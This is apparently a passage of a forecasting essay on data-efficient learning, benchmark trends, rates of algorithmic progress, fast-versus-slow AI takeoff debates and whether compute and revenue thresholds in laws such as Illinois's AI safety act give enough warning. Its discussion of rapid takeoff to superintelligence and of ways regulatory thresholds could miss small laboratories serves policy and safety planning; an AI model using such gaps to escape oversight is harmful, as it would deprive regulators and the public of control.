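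The ensemble's gain was real, but it took Q Labs about 112 times the compute of its first model. Data efficiency rose from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of ten, which saved about three quarters of the data. At that rate, each further tenfold saving would multiply compute by roughly 2,000, and the four more needed to close a 100,000-fold gap would multiply it by about 10¹³. The rate is rough because the two factors may use different reference models, but this method is still far from learning from little data with little compute. The capacity account also predicts this steep growth in compute for known algorithms.

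The other tracks show how quickly the returns fall. These were the best results near the end of April:

| Track | H100-hours | Error (nats) | Gain per tenfold increase in compute, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.0 | 3.332 | |
| One hour | 7.9 | 3.195 | 0.23 |
| Two hours | 15.7 | 3.150 | 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 2,176 | 3.001 | 0.07 |

The one-hour track holds compute nearly constant, so it better shows progress in the algorithms themselves. Entrants improved its record 19 times in 59 days, by 0.207 nats in total, and no single step gained more than 0.027. About half of the total came in the first five days, as entrants added techniques such as the SwiGLU activation function, which was already years old. After that, the gains were small and fairly regular. The costly-prior account predicts this kind of steady recovery, but a mature learning method running out of easy improvements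 would produce the same pattern.

One of the steps shows that a short test can undervalue an idea. In late April the same contributor added a schedule for weight decay (a penalty on large connection strengths) to both timed tracks and changed the learning rate. Together, these changes improved the one-hour record by 0.009 nats and the two-hour record by 0.038. Other differences between the two recipes may explain part of the gap, but a short test could easily lead researchers to reject a change that helps more in longer runs.

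### Buying the same result with less compute

Q Labs' later work reduced the compute needed without using more data. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) stopped training each member of the ensemble from scratch. They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles of two passes through the text, and saved a model at the end of each cycle. A high rate pushes the model away from its current solution and a low rate lets it settle into another, so the saved models differ. Each new model also learned to imitate the predictions of the one before. They used held-out text to decide how much weight to give each saved model.

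With 256 passes, this method reached an error of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. It matched those eight after about 56 passes, 4.6 times fewer than 256. Compute falls by less, because imitation requires an extra calculation from the previous model. If that adds a third to each pass, compute falls by a factor of about 3.5. At 960 passes the error was 2.987, which Mandal and colleagues put at 12.9 times the data efficiency of their reference model, up from 12 times at 256 passes. Nearly four times as much training improved data efficiency by about 8%.

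The method is a better algorithm in the ordinary sense, since it improves the trade-off between data and compute. But the gain is small enough that tuning and clever reuse could explain it, and the result takes a lot of compute to run. The best ensemble runs 128 models for every prediction, although eight of them gave most of the benefit.

Multiples such as 12.9 also depend on what the judges measure. On questions about grade-school science, physical common sense and exam science, the largest run's scores corresponded to data savings of 13.2, 14.7 and 19.9 times. The smaller run had achieved 17 times on the physical common sense questions, more than the largest run did. Standard errors were 0.010 to 0.013, about the size of the differences in accuracy, so these multiples are much less certain than they look. Error on unseen text is the safer measure for a trend.

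Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which coding agents tried to speed up this kind of search in a related contest, where the goal was to reduce the training steps needed to reach a target error. They made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 H200-hours (1.4 per run), and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a saving of 2%. By the earlier break-even formula, someone would have to train the model about 500,000 times to recover the compute. The search found something each time, which is evidence of steady progress, but it used a lot of compute for a small improvement.

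### Older benchmarks

Gains on BabyLM are harder to track because its organisers have changed the tasks and the data between rounds. In the first round, in 2023, the winners improved on a standard masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, but most gained little. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined filling in missing words with predicting the next one. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu et al., 2024) reported a strong relationship between an entrant's training compute and its average score. The 2025 round added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a teacher model, which makes its data harder to compare with a fixed corpus. Until the organisers rerun old winners on new tasks and record everyone's compute, nobody can reliably tell whether the gains were steady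 or sudden.

The Atari benchmark that allows 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play, per game has a longer stable record. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means the level of a human tester. The median score over the games was 0.14 for SimPLe in March 2019, 0.42 for SPR in July 2020 and 1.09 for EfficientZero in October 2021. EfficientZero more than doubled SPR's score and was the first to get a median above the human level on so little play. Its score is still close to the 1.13 we get for that date by extending a straight line through the two earlier scores on a logarithmic scale. The scores therefore give no sign of a jump, although two earlier points can't show how much scatter to expect.

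Progress then fell far behind the line. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 reached a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43, while the line predicts a median of nearly 7. Between the two versions of EfficientZero, a program called BBF reached a mean of 2.25 without EfficientZero's planning, mainly by using a bigger network and more updates per step of play. Like planning, these changes use extra computation to learn more from the same experience, which is consistent with the capacity account.

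Two recent systems extend this idea beyond small games. Dreamer 4 (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) learned a model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside that model. It obtained diamonds, which take a long chain of earlier steps, without playing the real game during training. It succeeded in under 1% of attempts, but it used about a hundredth as many hours of recordings as OpenAI's earlier VPT agent. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with text. The model first learns to write one document given a related one, then generates a large new corpus and trains on both the original and the new text. With the same training compute, this beat repeating the original text, and it captured up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. Unlike the paraphrases and invented conversations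 in earlier experiments, the new documents contain no knowledge from a larger outside model.

Both systems use their data more thoroughly by generating more material to process. They make a richer version of replay look more practical, but neither is evidence that people's data efficiency requires little computation.

### ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles. An agent enters an unfamiliar game without instructions, must work out the goal by acting, and scores higher the fewer actions it takes relative to people. Humans can solve every game. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score by a leading model at the March 2026 release was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

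In percentage points, that is a sudden gain. In log-odds, the three scores are −5.3, −0.84 and 0.52, a rise of about 1.1 a month until July and about 1.0 a month afterwards. The gain was therefore extremely fast but fairly steady, at least on three points. A line through the first two predicts 66% in September, so the September score was no surprise. The harness mattered as much as the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's context, so a chart that mixed the two harnesses would show a jump unrelated to learning.

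These models had also trained on vast amounts of text before they saw the games. ARC-AGI-3 limits what a model can experience inside a game but not what data it saw earlier, so it measures how well a learner uses a good prior. The result fits the costly-prior account, in which preparation makes later learning fast, although the preparation here was a training run, not an evolutionary search. The capacity account can also explain the result, because the models are large and reason at length before acting. The result gives no particular support to the compact-algorithm account, since the gain came from some of the largest developers and total data did not fall.

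It does weaken a belief Byrnes adds to that account, that LLMs lack the core of intelligence. A system with no ability to learn unfamiliar rules should not have gone from almost nothing to over 60%. He could reply that a game lasts minutes, while his argument is about skills that take months to build.

Large pretrained models have produced a sudden gain, which suggests that one can occur even if the compact-algorithm account is false. Suppose a judge had given a sudden gain a probability of 0.5 if the account is true and 0.05 if it is false. Seeing one would raise her confidence in the account from 20% to 71%. After seeing the pretrained models' results, she might raise the second probability to 0.3, and the same observation would then raise her confidence from 20% to only 29%. To keep the signal strong, she would have to count only gains by learners that started from random weights and used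 less compute as well as less data.

### How fast algorithms normally improve

Whether a gain is a jump depends on the ordinary rate of progress, which is in dispute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that three similar estimates of this rate measure different things. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement per year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold, and Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT estimated about 3-fold. Byrnes says the last estimate is about the cost of running models, which he thinks falls mainly because small models learn from ever better large ones.

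For training, he relies on a second paper by Gundlach's group, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The group started from an estimate that algorithms improved training efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments on individual innovations and a survey of others could account for less than 100-fold. Most of the remainder came from the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

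To see how this works, suppose that the old method's avoidable error falls as C^(−a), where C is compute, and the new method's falls as C^(−b), with b larger than a. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs an amount proportional to C^(b/a). The new method's advantage is therefore proportional to

C^(b/a − 1)

If b/a is 1.25, making training runs 10,000 times larger raises the advantage tenfold without any further invention. Byrnes complains that Epoch AI's method counts this growth as continuing algorithmic progress. He estimates that learning algorithms have improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and one correction to the balance between model size and data.

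Byrnes tries the idea on nanochat, a small project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2's 2019 performance for $73 instead of about $43,000. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering on particular chips and 8 for better data. The breakdown is a guess, and he says he is not an expert, but the large factor for data is plausible because nanochat trained on carefully selected educational text.

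Amodei's figure would mean a gain of about 16,000 times in seven years, which Byrnes can't reconcile with the known innovations. He suspects double counting, such as counting it as a gain when engineers restore chips to their old efficiency after a bigger cluster has slowed them down. Outsiders can't settle this, because the companies publish little about their methods. Byrnes says it feels odd to lecture Amodei on the subject.

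The disagreement affects how many years of progress a jump represents. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reported in September that the company had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. By Magic's account, this took roughly half the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020 and cost $0.5 million. If algorithms ordinarily improve threefold a year, a 50-fold saving is about three and a half years of progress. At Byrnes's 30% a year, it is about fifteen. The claim is the company's own, and the comparison is with open models, so the largest developers may have similar methods that they keep secret. Magic also attributes its advantage to many compounding improvements, which is steady progress even if the announcement was sudden.

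Byrnes cares about the trend because of an older argument over how quickly AI could take off. One side thinks researchers soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, unless they switch to a different kind of method. The other expects thousands of person-years of small improvements to add up to orders of magnitude. Byrnes takes the first side and thinks the modest record of LLMs supports it. Slowrun's gains fit his view reasonably well, since they came in a burst over the first five days and then slowed, though improvements were still arriving two months later.

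He also argues that the LLM trend, whatever its speed, would not carry over to the new kind of AI he expects. Much of the past gain came from better data, and his system would not depend on a training corpus for its abilities. It would also need very little compute to train, so researchers could test ideas far faster. Both reasons are good if his system exists, but whether it can exist is what is in dispute. If the new learner needed large training runs, its developers could test ideas no faster than anyone else.

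### How often technologies jump

Past trends give some idea of how surprising a sudden gain would be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. Of 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one jump of a century or more that was clearly out of line with the past. The first transatlantic telegraph cable caused one, and nuclear weapons caused another of about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight.

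The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is closer to an upper limit than an average. Their two AI cases showed no jump of even ten years' progress, either from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, or from any chess program between 1984 and 2018. On a separate page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says that no argument has convinced it that a large jump in AI is more likely than the very low base rate, but it considers the question open.

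*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. It classes 12 of them (24%) as having had a big jump, and guesses that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. This gives about a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, clear jump, and about a 0.1% chance in any one year. It raises the lifetime figure to 30% for AI, partly because of GPT-3, but calls this a rough judgement.

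A commenter objected that GPT-3 had followed a known scaling law, and that spending more to move along a predicted curve is different from a jump in technology. Slowrun's ensembles are a small example of gains from spending more. The distinction matters here because the compact-algorithm account predicts a jump in technology, whereas a jump in spending is compatible with any of the three accounts.

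How strongly a jump supports the compact-algorithm account depends heavily on how often jumps happen for other reasons. Suppose the account gives a 5% chance of a genuine jump next year on one benchmark named in advance. If the chance is otherwise 0.1%, as for technologies in general, the Bayes factor is 50, and a jump would raise the probability of the account from 20% to 93%. If AI benchmarks jump for other reasons 2% of the time, the factor is 2.5 and the probability rises to 38%. The speed of recent gains makes the 2% rate more believable than the 0.1% rate.

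### A learner that would look poor until the end

Even a careful trend test would miss a method that performs badly for most of its training. Gwern proposes such a method, but rates it "unlikely" to be right. It builds on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later begins to solve new ones. Memorising is a quick but brittle solution. Strong regularisation penalises it, and a high learning rate can push the network away from it towards a simpler rule that works more widely.

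Gwern suggests doing this on purpose with a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters and a small corpus of around 100 million words, filtered for variety. Developers would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate. For most of the run, the network would retain little, make frequent mistakes and score poorly on ordinary tests. Near the end, many abilities would appear together. Gwern points out that children also go through stages, make odd errors and forget nearly all of their early years.

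One pass through that corpus would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, close to Byrnes's figure for a human upbringing, but storing the parameters would take at least 100 terabytes. Hundreds of passes would take several times as much compute as training PaLM. Large companies could afford the experiment, but few researchers would try it, because they usually stop runs that look like failures and judge models on tests that reward memorised facts.

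Mandal and colleagues also raised and lowered the learning rate, as Gwern proposes, and their results are mildly discouraging. Models saved late in a long run drifted away from good solutions and became individually worse, with no sudden improvement. But their network had about 18 parameters per token of text, while Gwern's would have several hundred thousand, so this experiment hardly tests the proposal.

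Gwern's own test requires fewer resources. Researchers would take a task such as arithmetic, set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, and train small models in both the usual way and the new one. They would then compare how quickly each model's error on the hard problems fell as training continued, regardless of which model was ahead. Suppose the usual error falls as D^(−0.28), where D is the amount of training data, and the new method starts with three times the error but improves as D^(−0.56). The curves cross after about a 50-fold increase in data, because 3^(1/0.28) is about 50. Until then, the new method would rank behind the usual one on every list of records.

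If the proposal worked, it would be hard to assign to just one account. The recipe would be short and need little data, as the compact-algorithm account predicts, but the network would be far too large for a gaming GPU, as the capacity account predicts.

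## Which signals come early enough to change forecasts and policy

A signal can point clearly to one account and still arrive too late for anyone to act on it. Its practical value depends on how much time is left once people have noticed it and prepared a response:

usable warning = lead time − time to recognise the signal − time to respond

A signal comes early enough if its lead time, the time between its first appearance and the arrival of the capability it predicts, is longer than the time needed to recognise it and respond. If the lead time is shorter, the response would be ready only after the capability had arrived. Governments and laboratories can learn to recognise signals and respond faster, but they have little control over the lead time, which is shortest if the compact-algorithm account is right.

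### Why Byrnes expects two years at most

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI he describes will go from its first impressive result to superintelligence in 0 to 2 years, with only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In AI 2027, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions of person-years of research.

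His main reason is that he thinks the core of intelligence is simple, so little remains to be added once it works. He also thinks the hardest step for a learner that doesn't copy people is becoming useful at all. LLMs become useful quickly because they imitate human text, but in his view imitation also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to build its own understanding, and he expects that, as with AlphaZero, whatever took it to human level would take it further. For example, he says that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with sign language, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce any.

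From there, developers could improve the system with few new ideas, by adding neurons, running it faster, or making copies that share what each has learned. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would be far easier to use once somebody understood the principles. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself, which he thinks would only shorten an already short period.

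Training would cause little delay either. He expects researchers to take a couple of weeks, using something like ten H100 chips, to train a system from a random start to adult level. His estimate of a thousandth of the compute used on LLMs in 2022 is based on GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so one run would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of his brain-based figure of 6 × 10²². At peak speed, ten H100s would need 23 days for the lower figure and 70 for the higher. The earlier comparison with PaLM made his estimate look eight times more ambitious than it is. His range includes zero to allow for a single run that takes a system from irrelevant to superintelligent, perhaps within a week.

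Byrnes doubts that the public would see a weaker version first. A project with such small computing bills has no urgent need for revenue, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. A developer could decide to go slowly, but he thinks this would require excellent secrecy and a large lead over competitors, and would gain months at best.

### Christiano's argument for a gradual approach

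The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against such a short lead time in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first. That version would already transform the economy, because developers try to make AI useful and progress on a goal that people work on directly tends to be smooth. As a test, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year.

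A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss. It would start at least four years before the one-year doubling began. Allowing a year to recognise it and 18 months to respond leaves at least a year and a half of usable warning. But Christiano isn't certain a four-year doubling would come first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

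Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of fast takeoff, accepted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that the precursors need to have much effect. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. Christiano had argued in the essay that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for it. Yudkowsky thought that this argument explained why AI might turn out differently, but that it gave no positive reason to expect smooth progress.

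Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases and bats are weak analogies, since nobody was spending billions to improve them. His better argument is that a new kind of learner will struggle for attention and money until it can do things LLMs can't. If few people work on it, it won't get the effort that makes Christiano's curve smooth. But investors have put more than $1 billion into laboratories that pursue data efficiency. This weakens his argument, because a rich laboratory can afford to run an inefficient early version at large scale.

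One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. In response to Byrnes's challenge to name a bottleneck that would hold back a promising new system for years, he suggests that the first version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and that reducing this to the brain's level would take a long time.

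By his estimate, AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. If the new learner starts at Byrnes's 6 × 10²² FLOP, even a 300-fold increase would take it to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which many companies could afford. If it starts 1,000 times higher, the same improvement would take between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which only a few developers could afford and governments would have a good chance of noticing. The length of the warning therefore depends heavily on how inefficient the first working version is.

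Other commenters argued about whether any partial version of the algorithm would be useful. One pointed out that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of innovations that each helped on their own. Another replied that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they add the last part. Both could be right, because evolution and engineers may find the parts in a different order.

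### Whether AI has a hidden reserve

Byrnes cites the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people as evidence for a simple core. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, explains the human leap without one. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only slow genetic change carries over. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Once people could teach their children, some of this learning survived. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

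He argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve to release, because they already put most of their compute into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small learners and deleting each one. He doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final run. He still thinks a fast takeoff could happen through AI that contributes to AI research or AI that seeks out the training data it needs. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to test in advance.

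Pope's argument undermines the comparison with chimpanzees, but it assumes that developers are close to the best way of using their compute. He qualifies this by calling one large run the best *known* way. If somebody found a learner that needed 2 × 10²² FLOP, a cluster capable of a 10²⁶ FLOP run could train 5,000 of them, or try a far larger one. This 5,000-fold reserve of compute is tiny beside the billionfold one in Pope's account of human history, but it would be enough for a very fast takeoff. The compact-algorithm account differs from its rivals on whether this reserve exists, so we can't determine the lead time from Pope's argument.

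### Two years against one state law

A recent Illinois law gives a realistic figure for how long a policy response takes. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent yearly audits of large AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start on 1 January 2028, about 18 months after the signing.

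Suppose a signal appeared, legislators passed a similar law the moment they recognised it, and recognition took six months. That is quick, since an outside group would have to repeat the result and check what data and compute went into it. On Byrnes's longest estimate, the usable warning in months is

24 − 6 − 18 = 0

On a one-year lead time it is −12. Both figures leave out the time legislators need to draft and pass the law.

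Simpler duties can start sooner. The same Act requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, about six months after it was signed. With that response time, a two-year lead leaves 12 months of usable warning. But the state would learn only who the developers are.

Audits would start even later for a newcomer. A developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, and it then has 90 days before the audit duty applies. For a laboratory that first earned that much in 2028, the duty would begin around the start of April 2029.

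### Ranking the signals

The table below applies the formula to the compact-algorithm account, with times in years. The range of 0 to 2 years after the first impressive result comes from Byrnes, and the response time comes from Illinois. The other figures are illustrative and assume that a new learner wins data-efficiency contests for one to two years before its first impressive result, and that engineers need six months to a year to turn a theory of the cortex into a working program. For the search-cost experiments, the lead time runs from the end of 2027 to the arrival dates implied by Byrnes's mid-2025 guess of 5 to 25 years.

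| Signal | Lead time | Time to recognise | Time to respond | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-cost experiments that report at the end of 2027 | 2.5 to 22.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 to 20 |
| Sudden gain on a data-efficiency benchmark | 1 to 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 to 2 |
| Simple learning rule in the cortex | 0.5 to 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 to 0.5 |
| Small laboratory matches frontier models | 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2 to 0 |

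The most striking results tend to come latest. A valid match by a small laboratory would be the strongest evidence for the account, with a Bayes factor of about 10 in the earlier illustration, but by then the new learner would already be doing something impressive. A cortical rule might be found earlier without anyone recognising its power, because the surest test is to build a program that uses the rule and see whether it learns well.

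Benchmarks could give earlier notice. Byrnes compares the future algorithms he predicts, shortly before they become superintelligent, to probabilistic programming today, which has some benchmark wins, a few niche uses and enthusiastic supporters, but which most people ignore. Someone tracking small contests might notice such a method while it was still obscure, but would also raise false alarms, because contest scores jump for many other reasons.

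Experiments that measure how much search it takes to find the algorithm can give the earliest signal, because researchers can run them before anyone has it. The results can't be used to predict when the algorithm will be found, but they can raise or lower the probability of each account. For example, if a small search found a short rule that works on unfamiliar tasks, the compact-algorithm account would become more likely. That may be enough to change what a government prepares for.

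If the costly-prior account is right, the search-cost experiments rank first again, because they estimate how much of the search remains. Benchmarks come next, because steady gains on them allow forecasts years ahead. Finding a learning rule in the cortex would still leave a long wait, because engineers would also have to copy the brain's drives, and Marblestone expects the mapping project needed for that to take more than a few years. A small laboratory that matched the frontier would probably have copied a larger model, so its result would mean only that more people had an existing capability.

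Under the capacity account, data centre construction may give more warning than any of these signals. One commenter on Knoche's post expects hardware for quadrillion-parameter models to be widely available in three to five years. If a simple cortical rule appeared today and needed such hardware, the usable warning would be between six months and two and a half years. Benchmarks that record compute would be the most useful signal, and the search-cost experiments would help by showing how much of a prior's advantage extra computation can replace. A small laboratory could match the frontier only with far more compute than the signal allows.

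Even then, the warning could be short. The same commenter thinks a working prototype of whatever LLMs lack could appear at any time and reach frontier scale within a year. Developers did this in 2025 with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Subtracting six months and 18 months from one year gives −1 year.

A plan to act once the evidence is clear will therefore mostly be in time when delay would have done the least harm. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of actors could soon train a superintelligence, and a match would come too late to give any usable warning. If he is wrong, the developers are probably few and large, their spending is visible, and mistakes in timing are easier to correct.

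### What compute and revenue thresholds miss

Current rules on advanced AI mostly apply to developers above a certain size. Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It requires audits only of developers that also have more than $500 million in revenue. According to Skadden, California and New York use the same compute measure, and New York's law, the RAISE Act, also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

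The next table compares these lines with Byrnes's estimate for one upbringing and with Knoche's minimum of about 1,000 consumer GPUs running for a year. It includes the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on every training run that supporters of an international treaty have proposed, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Multiple of Byrnes's 6 × 10²² | Multiple of Knoche's minimum, 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
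|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, California and New York | 10²⁶ | 1,700 | 38 |
| EU presumption | 10²⁵ | 170 | 4 |
| Proposed treaty cap | 10²⁴ | 17 | 0.4 |

If Byrnes's estimate is right, all of these lines are far too high. One upbringing would take about 42,000 H200 chip-hours and cost roughly $83,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who thinks a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, put the price at $200,000 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 in five years. Universities, small companies and some individuals could pay that, which is why Byrnes expects regulation to be so difficult. He thinks knowing where every large data centre is and what code it is running would help governments only a little.

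Knoche expects limits on training compute to keep working, but his minimum estimate of the compute required is below both the American and the European thresholds. About 200 H200 chips could perform that much computation in a year for under $4 million. An enforceable limit would have to be closer to the proposed cap and cover clusters of that size. If the true requirement were 100 times his minimum, the existing thresholds would cover it.

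The thresholds can also miss a laboratory with plenty of compute. With half of its latest $1 billion, Flapping Airplanes could rent about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to become a frontier developer in Illinois. It has no product, so its revenue would probably be far below the level that requires an audit. It would still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a report when it deployed a model. If Byrnes is right that the new AI won't be deployed before it becomes dangerous, the deployment report would come too late. Below 10²⁶ operations, the Act only encourages developers to report incidents.

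Some Illinois legislators have noticed the gap, and wrote in a separate bill that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Under the Act that passed, the state's first report with recommended updates is due by 1 January 2029, two and a half years after the signature. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the Act's threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. That growth would give regulators more models to oversee but would not extend their oversight to small laboratories.

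Ordinary algorithmic progress also weakens compute thresholds over time, though how fast is disputed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, while an older estimate is 3-fold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would come within the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 months at 60-fold a year, 20 months at 16-fold and just over four years at 3-fold.

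Forethought gives a reason to expect a cap to last longer. Gundlach's group had found that much of the apparent progress came from methods that help more as training runs grow. Efficiency improved about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only about 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is a doubling every 13 months instead of every seven, so a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take about seven years. MIRI's figures describe models trained with less compute catching up with those trained with more, and a later model can sometimes learn from the output of an earlier one. Under a strict cap, nobody could train new, larger models to copy from, so the slower rate is probably the better guide. Neither estimate covers a new kind of learner that needs 1,000 times less compute from the start.

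Forethought raises a concern about plans that let training runs grow while limiting algorithmic research. If new methods have larger effects at larger scales, researchers will find them more easily as compute grows, even with poor tests. On this argument, limiting compute without limiting research looks more promising than the reverse.

### What to do now and what can wait

Whether to prepare for a compact algorithm before any signal appears depends on how long the preparation takes. Suppose a measure costs c and prevents harm worth b if the compact-algorithm account is true and the measure is ready in time. Let p be the probability of the account, and q the chance that work begun at the signal finishes in time. Acting now is worth pb − c. If the signal always appears when the account is true and never otherwise, waiting is worth p(qb − c), or nothing if qb is less than c. Acting now is therefore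 better when

b/c > (1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

or, if nothing begun at the signal could be ready in time, when b/c > 1/p.

The table uses a probability of 20%, a recognition time of six months, and a lead time equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 months.

| Time to respond | Chance of being ready in time (q) | Act now if the benefit is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0% | 5 times the cost |
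| 12 months | 25% | 5.3 times |
| 6 months | 50% | 8 times |
| 3 months | 62.5% | 10.7 times |

The case for starting early is therefore strongest for measures that take a long time. Byrnes wants researchers to work out now how to make brain-like AI safe and how to test it in isolation, because he expects there will be no time to do so once such AI looks promising. That work would lose some of its value if he is wrong, but the effort is small compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. The search-cost experiments are worth starting early whichever account is right, and so is agreeing on a list of benchmarks that require contestants to record their compute. Byrnes also suggests that governments announce that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

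Legislators could speed up some slow measures by passing them in advance with a trigger. A law might require a laboratory of any size to undergo an outside safety test once its model passed a named test using less than a stated amount of data and compute. If the trigger cut the response time from 18 months to three, a signal with a two-year lead would give 15 months of warning instead of none. Recognising the signal three months sooner would add only three months of warning.

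Reporting rules for large training runs are worth keeping whichever account is true. They are essential if the capacity account is right, and they might still reveal an inefficient first version on a big cluster if Byrnes's compact-algorithm account is right. A government should abandon compute limits only after an independent group has trained a capable general model from random weights with little compute.

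Restrictions on small-scale research should wait for much stronger evidence, since they would burden thousands of harmless projects if the compact-algorithm account is false. Even if the account is true, the restrictions might fail. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI he expects will come from researchers who test toy models and publish their papers and code, and he considers regulation of that work too unlikely to be worth discussing. He recalls that US export restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop its spread and that courts found them unconstitutional.

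### Whether to publish a signal

All this assumes that somebody reports the signal, but publishing a result that reveals a powerful new method may help others copy it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects takeoff to become much sharper if word gets out about how the new AI works. If its developers keep quiet, though, outsiders can't assess the risk publicly, and few people can work on making the system safe. He doesn't think a ban on closed-source AI would solve this, because the ban would spread the method faster and a small group with a few chips could ignore it.

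TRM, a tiny puzzle-solving model, followed a similar model, HRM, within about four months, and was simpler and scored higher. This gives some idea of how quickly others can build on a published method. A compact general algorithm would attract far more people to build on it.

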